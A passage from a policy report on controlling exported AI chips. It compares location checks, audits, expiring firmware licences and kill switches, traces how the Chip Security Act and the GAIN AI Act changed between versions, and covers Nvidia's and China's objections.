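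A smuggler may be able to avoid a location check without attacking it, by keeping the chip disconnected from the server. The server then records a missed check but can't determine where the chip is. Chips held lawfully may also fail to respond, because they are in storage, under repair or in one of the data centres that are "air-gapped" (have no outside network connection). So the rules have to specify how long a chip may go without responding and what the exporter must do after that.

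A chip's failure to respond to a location check, even if unexplained, could have been useful in the known smuggling cases. The dummy servers that inspectors allegedly saw in the Super Micro case could not have produced the right signatures without the real chips. At Megaspeed, where Nvidia reportedly could not account for about 50,000 GPUs, a monthly check would have identified the chips that did not respond, and Nvidia could have asked to see them before delivering more.

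The location check would not stop companies in China from renting chips abroad. If a company in Beijing uses a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip still passes because it is where it should be. The check would also do little about chips already in China, since their owners have no reason to install the software.

### Satellites, audits and declarations

A satellite receiver can find its position to within a few metres outdoors. Most data centres are windowless buildings full of metal, though, so the weak signals rarely reach the racks, and the operator would need an antenna on the roof. The receiver would then give the antenna's position, and something would still have to link that position to a particular chip.

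An auditor can open the rack, read the serial numbers and check customer records, even in a building whose computers are cut off from outside networks. But audits need staff and often the local government's consent, and the equipment can be moved between visits. A declaration takes little effort because the company only has to state that all its chips are accounted for. It is useful if the company controls its machines and tells the truth.

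| Method | Accuracy | Main cost | Privacy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | Software and a network of servers | Reveals the approximate region | The chip's user, and the location of a silent chip |
| Satellite positioning | Metres outdoors, poor indoors | Receivers and antennas | Reveals the exact site | Chips without a signal, and false signals |
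| On-site audit | The exact rack | Staff and travel | Outsiders see the site | Moves between visits, and dummy equipment |
| Company declaration | Depends on the company's records | Paperwork | Reveals little that is new | Lies and honest mistakes |

The methods work better together. For example, pings could check every connected chip daily, and auditors could visit sites where many chips had stopped responding.

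### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga led the House version. The Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require "location verification" on chips before export to any country, including close allies. It covered everything in the control entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them (3A090 and 4A090), plus some related entries, and so included Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card.

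The House soon began to loosen these terms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July, doubled the main deadline to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, which makes it easier for checks outside the chip to meet the requirement.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Huizenga said the bill had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the administration (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The bill would now let Commerce choose among several kinds of mechanism, including audits and ping-based checks.

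In June Huizenga offered the bill as an addition to the defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is softer again:

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification | Reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern" | The same, so far as Commerce's own study recommends it |
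| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reporting to BIS | Required if a licence holder has credible information of diversion or tampering | Required if a check can't confirm that a chip is not diverted | Commerce may require it |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The committee's March version would require exporters to report more cases than the original May 2025 bill. A chip that stops responding is not in itself credible information that someone has moved it, so under the original bill the exporter might have had nothing to report. Under the March version, the exporter would have to report that it could not confirm the chip's location, but would first have a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism. The repair time matters because false alarms could be common. If a million chips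 abroad were checked monthly and 0.1% of the checks failed for innocent reasons, BIS would get a thousand reports a month without it.

The June amendment covers only products designed or marketed for AI data centres, which would leave out the RTX 4090. The amendment can't require changes to a chip's hardware for location verification, and it exempts plants that only manufacture other companies' designs, which is mostly what TSMC does. Commerce may set different rules for different regions and companies, so it could ask for declarations in Germany and pings in Malaysia. It may also waive requirements that unduly burden American competitiveness, if it meets other conditions and gives Congress 30 days' notice.

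A declaration would have to come from a company with its headquarters in the United States, a subsidiary of one, or another company that Commerce considers reliable. American companies would also have to certify that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips. Amazon or Microsoft could probably do this for their own data centres abroad. Super Micro is also American, but it could not have certified this for servers it had sold to someone else. A Malaysian operator might need audits or pings, while an American competitor in the same country would only have to file a declaration.

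The June terms may have changed before the House's final defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld describe this part of the bill as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Negotiators did soften the Match Act, according to the former US official Chris McGuire. If the June deadlines survived and Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its study by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and finish them by the end of 2027.

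### The clause on kill switches and geofencing

The May 2025 bill directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and to verify what a chip is computing. Commerce then had to require whatever additional mechanisms it judged appropriate. The bill didn't mention kill switches, but that requirement could have led to remote disabling, which Nvidia strongly opposes.

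The June amendment removes both items from the study. It also adds a safeguard clause, which states that nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or anything that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.

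The amendment does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it leaves room to argue about whether Commerce could choose to require one. It also preserves the department's other powers under export law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes too far in describing similar wording as an explicit ban on kill switches.

The group's assurances about privacy have a similar weakness. It says that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report, but neither the May 2025 bill nor the June amendment guarantees this. Both let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip and demand the information it needs to do so. Commerce might never use these powers, and the group is right that operators already collect more revealing data, such as each chip's power use.

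### Is it feasible?

The industry's best-known objection is the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), dated 3 March, three weeks before the committee vote. In it, the association rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Its president, John Neuffer, said the association opposed illicit diversion but that rushing to legislate costly and unproven features could undermine trust in American chips.

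Nvidia is a member of the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had said it could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

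Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself, but it fits with other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the physics is simple.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. Newsroom America reports that the data could indicate which country the chips are in, and that Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to install it, so an honest operator can use it to find a missing server, but a smuggler will leave it off. That choice fits Nvidia's preference for "optional software features, controlled by the user", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia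 Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*.

The association and Foster could both be right, because they may mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia can very probably make an H100 answer a timed message. It is harder to make the check work for several manufacturers, in every country that buys their chips, and against owners who want to defeat it. Trade groups have asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that nobody can validate the technology at that scale without deploying it.

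Critics have a reasonable case against making pings compulsory everywhere, but it is much weaker against the June amendment. A company with an air-gapped data centre could use audits, and Commerce could try pings in a few high-risk countries first. The amendment also requires a study of feasibility and cost before the rules take effect.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that location verification could make the chips less secure. Any program that answers outside messages gives attackers another possible way in. The added risk could be small if the check uses a channel that operators already maintain, and larger if manufacturers have to write new software in a hurry.

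The bill could also put off buyers even if the software is safe. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify chips' locations but argues that a mandate would look like growing US government control over the technology. Such suspicions already exist in China, where the internet regulator said in July 2025 that it was investigating Nvidia over concerns that the H20 might contain tracking or shut-down features.

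### Who would pay, and who would benefit?

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the committee version BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total through 2031. The yearly cost would be about 1% of the bureau's present annual budget. Those employees would have to process licence applications, finish the regulations, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress.

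The estimate gives little idea of what companies would pay. It puts the cost to the private sector below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive, but it counts only what companies that don't need an export licence would spend on providing information. It leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms that licence holders would need, because the budget rules don't treat new conditions for getting a licence as mandates.

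A ping-based check would probably be cheap for each chip. If it cost the industry a hypothetical $200 million a year and exporters sold a million chips a year at about $30,000 each, it would add $200, or 0.7%, to the price of a chip. Audits would cost more where sites are small or remote. Manufacturers might lose more money if customers who refuse tracking stop buying from them, but that loss is much harder to estimate.

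Six tracking and security firms wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 to support the bill, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that better verification would bring chipmakers faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. But a mandate would also create customers for firms that sell such technology, so their support is weak evidence that chipmakers would benefit.

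Their argument about export approvals has some basis in the bill. The June amendment would have Commerce recommend ways to relax export controls for countries whose chips have security mechanisms. An operator in Malaysia might accept a monthly ping in exchange for quicker licences. But the bill doesn't guarantee quicker licences, and Commerce could impose the checks while keeping every existing licence requirement.

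### Is the bill too weak?

Rehman, a blogger who supports checks on chips and claims no legal expertise, thinks the committee version requires too little. It permits "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. An operator that knows the date can borrow servers for the day or move incriminating equipment elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones for this reason. Commerce could still require surprise audits under the bill, but a department under pressure to keep costs down could accept a scheduled annual visit instead.

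Rehman also objects to the deadlines. Foster originally planned to give Commerce six months to write the rules, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, and the May 2025 bill set roughly the same deadline. The committee version allows a year for the basic mechanisms. Commerce has until two years after enactment to assess stronger ones and up to two more years to require them. If Trump signed such a bill at the end of 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

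The deadlines are upper limits, and Rehman urges Americans to press Commerce to move faster. But Rehman understates the case for some of the extra time, because a hasty software update to hundreds of thousands of chips could introduce a security flaw or interrupt customers' work. Audits and declarations need no new technology, so Commerce could require them in high-risk countries well before a ping-based system is ready.

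Rehman also objects that the record of chips is optional, which is perhaps the most important complaint for enforcement. A ping from one data centre shows that a particular chip is there. But without a common list of which chips went to whom, BIS would find it hard to notice that thousands sold through different server makers to related companies had all stopped responding. Keeping such a list would require much less technology than locating the chips, but it would also give the government the detailed record of customers that privacy critics fear.

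## Should a government be able to disable the chips or license their use remotely?

A kill switch that works over a network is hard to justify for AI accelerators. Smugglers could defeat it by keeping the chips offline, and lawful customers would bear the risk of its misuse. A licence that expires unless a regulator renews it would hinder smugglers more, but it would also let the regulator disable a lawful owner's chips by not renewing the licence. No US chip rule in force requires either mechanism. Nvidia says its chips do not and should not have kill switches, but Chinese regulators have questioned whether they do.

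### Four kinds of control

People in this debate often use "backdoor" and "kill switch" for any outside control over a chip. The table separates four designs, all of which use a secret key to authorise commands.

| | Secret backdoor | Disclosed kill switch | Expiring licence | Usage-limiting module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | Whoever planted it | The manufacturer or a government | One or more regulators | The owner, a regulator or a group of states |
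| What the owner can see | Nothing | That the switch exists | How much use the licence still allows | The design and the rules, if published as planned |
| If the connection fails | The chip keeps working | The chip keeps working | The chip works until the licence runs out | The chip works until an update is due |
| If someone steals the key | The thief can use the backdoor | The thief can disable connected chips | The thief can issue licences | The thief may be able to change the rules |
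| If the keyholder loses the key | The backdoor is useless | The switch is useless | Chips stop as licences run out | Chips stop as updates fall due |
| Status | No public evidence of one in Nvidia's chips | Exists in other equipment | Published design | Proposal, with some parts available |

Governments have used backdoors before. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to more than a hundred countries. Proving that a chip has no backdoor is also hard. If a hidden function responded only to a secret 128-bit number, a tester might have to try 2¹²⁸ numbers to find it.

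Disclosed kill switches can work well against thieves. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Ukraine, but could not start it in Chechnya because it had been locked remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. AI accelerators are harder to disable remotely because they can train a model in a building with no outside connection, where a shutdown command would not reach them.

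### How an expiring licence would work

An expiring licence solves this problem because the chip stops working unless it receives permission to continue. CNAS and the research organisation RAND both proposed such mechanisms in January 2024, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. RAND also proposed a "fixed set", which would limit which other chips a chip can exchange data with, to prevent buyers from joining many small systems into a training cluster.

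Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, turned the licensing idea into a simple design called offline licensing. It runs in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip:

1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence, a small file that names the chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's work).
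2. The chip checks the regulator's digital signature. It also checks that the licence is meant for this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the licence as used and starts work, counting down the cycles.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. Without one, it refuses to compute anything.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about six days on an H100 running at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second. The chip needs no network connection, so the operator of an air-gapped data centre could email a list of its chips to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

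Shorter licences restrict smugglers more but are riskier for honest owners. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would take about 12 days on 10,000 H800s. A smuggler with such a cluster would have to stop halfway under a six-day licence, but could finish the run seven times under a 90-day one. With short licences, however, a failure at the regulator could stop honest owners' work within a week. Owners could store several licences in advance, but so could smugglers. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

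The chip's hardware also limits how short licences can be. The safest place to record used licences is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but not repair, and Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence used one fuse and a chip had 100, six-day licences would run out in less than two years. Each licence would have to cover at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years. A chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its licence.

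Someone who stole the regulator's key could forge licences to keep smuggled chips running, but could not directly switch off anyone else's chips. If the thief also broke into a data centre, he could give its chips a forged licence with a very high serial number. They would then reject every genuine licence, because a chip accepts only a licence with a higher number than the last. Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each licence, so that one stolen key is not enough to forge one.

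A chip owner could also attack the chip itself, for example by tampering with the wires that carry the cycle count. Petrie thinks such attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Flaws in firmware are more worrying because an attacker can easily repeat the method on other chips. An owner who never updates a chip could exploit a known flaw indefinitely.

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 already has the most important security features, including a check that stops it from running altered or outdated firmware. But these estimates depend on details that Nvidia doesn't publish. The H100 prototypes that supporters of the Chip Security Act mention only check location.

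Other proposals are less drastic or give control to someone else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) would let a chip slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. That would be safer for a hospital or a power company, but a smuggler would still get some use from the chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests periodic authorisation by the compute provider to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not to replace export controls.

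Chips already in China would be largely out of reach, as they are for location checks. Petrie suggests incentives for installing the firmware, such as keeping a warranty or the right to buy more chips, but these mean little to someone who bought from a smuggler.

### A module that enforces agreed limits

An expiring licence controls whether a chip runs, but not what it does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, FlexHEG, that could control both. Each accelerator would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would check all the data and instructions going in and out.

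The second processor could produce evidence, such as a signed statement that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. The statement would not reveal the model or the exact amount. The processor could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run that exceeds an agreed size. The owner could choose the rules, or every change could require approval from several governments.

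If someone opened the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and could burn out the chip. Petrie and colleagues want to keep this tamper response separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the second processor could require regular firmware updates, such as every three months, and block the chip if one didn't arrive. Whoever signs the updates would therefore have much the same power as the issuer of an expiring licence.

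The designers want the whole system to be open source, and they suggest that experts from rival countries take sample chips apart to check that they match the plans. Buyers who suspect a backdoor would then have much better evidence than the manufacturer's word, but these checks would not ensure that the rules built into the chips are wise. The module also can't distinguish users who look for flaws in a computer system to repair them from those who want to exploit them, because the computation is the same.

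Most of the proposed technology does not exist yet. Nvidia's chips can already encrypt data and sign reports on their configuration, but an enclosure that resists tampering by a determined government would take years to develop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofits and using a server's network card to enforce the controls, which would be quicker but probably less secure.

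Countries would also have to want to stay in such an agreement. A simple model by Petrie and colleagues suggests that they would if a country that broke the agreement had at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, uncontrolled development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth not much more than 1.5 times the present balance of power. At these limits, if the present balance counts as 1 and defeat or catastrophe as 0, breaking the agreement is worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01, almost the same as keeping it, so a slightly more optimistic government would leave.

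### Nvidia's argument

On 5 August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs are used in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and supercomputers. A built-in way to disable them, he argued, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because an enemy who got hold of it could attack all these systems at once.

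Reber argued on technical grounds that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single failure can bring down a system. A kill switch is a single point of failure by design, and a manufacturer can't easily remove it from the hardware if someone finds a flaw. He pointed out that governments and companies had worked together to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor flaws, and that companies are normally expected under the law to repair vulnerabilities instead of creating them.

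Reber also argued that kill switches would damage trust in American technology. Some supporters compare them to the functions that let people find or erase a lost phone, but Reber replied that the phone's owner chooses to use those. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. In his view, governments have enough other tools to protect national security.

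Some of Reber's examples are weaker arguments against the present bills than against a general mandate. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act covers only data-centre chips, so it would leave out the game consoles and casino machines he also mentioned. But hospitals and banks increasingly rely on programs that run in data centres, and they could lose service if someone disabled the chips there.

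### Why the Clipper Chip failed

Reber's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen in. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During a call, the chip also sent a "Law Enforcement Access Field", which contained the call's temporary key in encrypted form. With a court's permission, the police could obtain both halves of the chip's key and decrypt the call.

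In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the access field's validity check was only 16 bits long. A user could try fake fields until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The other phone would then accept the call, but the police could not decrypt it.

Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the access its designers had added for the police. He did not show that strangers could listen to calls, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor.

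The project also failed commercially. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and political support soon disappeared. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not examine it properly. Foreign customers could get other encryption and had little reason to buy a phone that the American government could listen to.

The Clipper Chip is an imperfect comparison for AI accelerators. O'Grady (2026), a critic of kill switches, notes in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* that the Clipper Chip threatened the confidentiality of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Accelerators also have fewer substitutes than encryption had in the 1990s, so buyers may tolerate more control. Still, Blaze's discovery is a warning to designers of chip licences, because smugglers would look for the same kind of flaw.

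### Which objections survive?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a backdoor is hidden and undocumented, while the location checks it supports would be transparent and under the owner's control. It quotes Reber's own distinction between hardware backdoors and software that users control. This is a good defence of location checks, which don't affect what the chip can do, but a much weaker one of expiring licences, because an owner would know about the licence but could not refuse it and keep using the chip.

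Another reply is that remote management is already common. Most data-centre servers contain a small management computer that lets the operator switch the machine off remotely. The security software Absolute Persistence is built into more than 600 million devices and still works after the hard drive is replaced, according to its maker's advertisement, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Nvidia itself sells software that lets several users share a GPU and slows down without a valid licence, although the GPU still works without that software.

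These examples show that remote control is technically ordinary, but not that it is safe. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in widely used server management software that let them in without a password. Also, in most of these examples the owner controls the function or has agreed to it, whereas a compulsory licence would give that control to somebody else.

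Nvidia's H100 already runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a thief with the signing key could write harmful firmware that the chip would accept. Hackers stole code-signing certificates from Nvidia in 2022, and criminals used them to make malicious programs look genuine. Nvidia has also undone one of its own restrictions by mistake, when it released a driver in 2021 that removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining.

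A licence would add a second key and, more importantly, require continual approval. Today an owner can refuse an update and keep using the chip, but under a licence the owner would depend on the regulator for as long as the chip was in use. Requiring two of three regulators to sign would protect against one stolen key or one regulator that stops working, but not against a government that controlled all three.

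The objection to secrecy does not apply to an open, audited licence, and the danger from hackers depends a good deal on the design. Nvidia's objections about dependence and lost trust remain much stronger, because they concern the government's power to disable chips at all. An audit can show that only the regulator can stop a chip, but a foreign buyer may still worry that the regulator will stop it.

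### China's summons of Nvidia

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, soon after the US government agreed to allow H20 sales again. It asked the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 and provide documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

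The regulator published no analysis of an H20, no suspicious code and no case of someone tracking or disabling the chip. It cited only what American politicians wanted and what experts thought possible. This evidence can justify questions from a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the H20 has a tracking or shutdown function.

Nvidia denied the allegation at once, and Reber's statement followed five days later. The statement told Beijing that the chips had no kill switches and Washington that they should never have any, as Brodkin reported in *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch* (2025). MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) described it as an attempt to reassure both regulators and the public.

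On 10 August, after Nvidia's denial, a social media account linked to Chinese state television said the H20 was unsafe and might allow a remote shutdown. *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip “back doors” for China* (Gülen, 2025) reported further denials from the company the next day. Days later, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some server shipments that they suspected would end up in China. The trackers were separate devices in the packaging or the servers, not functions of Nvidia's chips, but they made Chinese suspicions harder to dismiss. Beijing later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

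The episode gives some support to Nvidia's argument about trust, because a mere proposal in Congress gave China a reason to question a product already on sale. However, Beijing also wanted to promote Chinese chips, so it might have found another reason.

### What US bills and rules require

| Measure | Would it require remote disabling? |
|---|---|
| BIS chip rules in force | No |
| Representative Foster's plan, 2025 | Yes, in the form of chips that do not start without proper authorisation |
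| Chip Security Act, Senate bill of May 2025 | Not directly, but Commerce could have required it after a study |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 amendment | No, but it contains no clear ban |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Yes, for AI systems but not for chips |

Representative Bill Foster's plan came closest to a chip licence. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a lawmaker's 2025 proposal for mandatory location verification and "boot restrictions". A chip that cannot start without authorisation would not need a separate shutdown command.

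The U.S. Senate bill would have ordered a study of ways to modify smuggled chips. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment drops that study, but Commerce would still study "any other method" it considered appropriate to prevent unauthorised use. Commerce could later require improved mechanisms, and would have to give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks when it did.

Commerce might not need the Act. BIS already attaches detailed conditions to exports of the H200, so it could probably approve exports to a particular country on the condition that the chips carry an expiring licence. The amendment does not change such powers.

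O'Grady writes that the Chip Security Act mandates a kill switch, which is wrong for both of these versions.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). James (2026) reports in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* that it covers models that cost at least $100 million to train. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The developer would carry out the order on its own system, so other customers of the same data centre could keep working.

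### The risk of abuse

A government that can stop smuggled chips by withholding licences can stop lawful ones in the same way. Petrie mentions this as an advantage, because regulators could delay licences broadly if they discovered very dangerous capabilities in an AI system. But withholding licences would also stop the chips if the regulator's real purpose were to win a trade dispute.

Allies have reason to take the risk of a remote shutdown seriously. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images through a government programme while it was pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia. It restored access about a week later. Although the case involved images rather than chips, it shows that an American government may cut off a partner during a war. O'Grady warns that kill switches would strengthen European fears that Washington could shut down American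 technology at will.

The US government has similar fears about other countries' products. In January 2025 BIS restricted Chinese technology in connected cars, partly because of the risk that someone could control them remotely, and the new defence bill would write a ban on Chinese vehicles into law, as Shepardson and Freifeld report. Europeans would have similar reason to worry about the chips that run their hospitals and banks.

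The June amendment would give American users some legal protection, because its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States. But manufacturers often use the same firmware everywhere, so a licensing function built for export might be present but inactive in American chips. A later Congress or administration could try to activate it, and could then pressure a university or company by delaying its licences.

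Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, so that none could easily use the system for its own political aims. This would protect the states that have a vote, but perhaps not a small country without one or a dissident whom all the voting governments dislike. A module that only verifies how people use chips would be safer because it could not stop a computation, though governments could still punish people for what it revealed.

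Other safeguards could reduce the danger without removing it. Licences could last for months, owners could appeal a refusal before the old licence ran out, and chips could slow down instead of stopping. Each of these would also help smugglers to some extent. The case for accepting that trade-off is strongest where the alternative is no sale. A buyer in Malaysia might accept an expiring licence to get chips that BIS would otherwise block it from buying, but a German hospital would gain nothing if the same licence arrived in an update for chips it already owned.

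## Do governments also restrict their own large companies?

No US rule limits how many accelerators an American company may buy, or how large a cluster it may build at home. Congress has considered a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and BIS once proposed requiring quarterly reports on the largest clusters, but neither plan took effect. China does restrict its own companies. Its regulators have told firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to stop ordering certain Nvidia chips, and in July 2026 the regulators offered these firms a limited number of H200s, reportedly for training only.

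### What applies to American companies

American AI laws mostly use computing power to decide which developers have extra duties. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model from the start of this report would just exceed that threshold. The largest of these developers must publish their safety plans, but the law doesn't limit how many chips they can buy. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, if passed, wouldn't limit chip purchases either.

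Electricity has been a more practical limit. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying in October 2025 that "maybe the bottleneck is power", though he thought chips might become the bottleneck later. Microsoft's finance chief said the same week that her company had been short of space or power, not processors.

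### The GAIN AI Act: Americans first

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have restricted sellers to help American buyers. Its sponsors included the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer. Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H200s to Alibaba. Under the bill, the sale would have gone like this:

1. Nvidia publishes a notice and gives American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips.
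2. An American company that wants some or all of them gets preference if it takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
3. Nvidia certifies that it has no backlog of American orders for this chip or a comparable one, that it can't reasonably foresee the sale causing one in the next 12 months, and that it isn't offering foreigners better terms.
4. BIS refuses the licence if the certification is missing.

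The backlog clause was potentially much stricter than the right of first refusal. If an American start-up used that right to buy 2,000 of the chips, Nvidia could still apply to sell the other 8,000 to Alibaba, whereas under the backlog clause a single overdue American order for a comparable chip would block the whole sale. But the bill defined a backlog as orders the seller can't fill within commercially standard lead times, so a year's wait might not count if everyone in the industry waits a year.

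The bill also covered more chips than BIS's main test did. It applied to a data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second whatever the chip's TPP, so Nvidia could not have avoided the requirement by selling the H20.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supported the bill. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, its spokesman MacKenzie pointed out that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China more powerful than the H100. Microsoft also supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

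The bill would have helped smaller developers less than its name suggests. It barred officials from choosing between American buyers, so if Microsoft and a university wanted the same 2,000 chips, Nvidia would have decided who got them. The university would have heard about the sale and had a chance to bid, but the bill didn't reserve a share for it or prevent Microsoft from buying everything on offer.

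Brookings objected that foreign buyers would offer less for chips they might lose at the last minute, and that competitors could exploit the public notices. The second objection is weaker, because the bill did not require sellers to publish customers' names, prices or delivery dates. Brookings also argued that regulators could easily second-guess a seller's forecast of next year's orders, especially since a delay at a manufacturer such as TSMC could cause a backlog that no chip designer had foreseen.

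The think tank CSIS complained that the bill would restrict even chips that pose no threat to national security (*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*). This is true, because the bill's right of first refusal is meant to deal with shortages in America, whether or not the foreign buyer is dangerous. If American companies were short of electricity instead of chips, few would have used that right.

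The Senate included the bill in its defence bill, which passed by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The White House adviser David Sacks had urged Republican senators to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The House's version omitted it, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December after Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

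BIS revived part of the idea within weeks by making exporters of H200-class chips certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. The April version of the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require BIS itself to certify to Congress, before each licence, that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans, including high-bandwidth memory, which the foundry condition in BIS's January rule does not cover.

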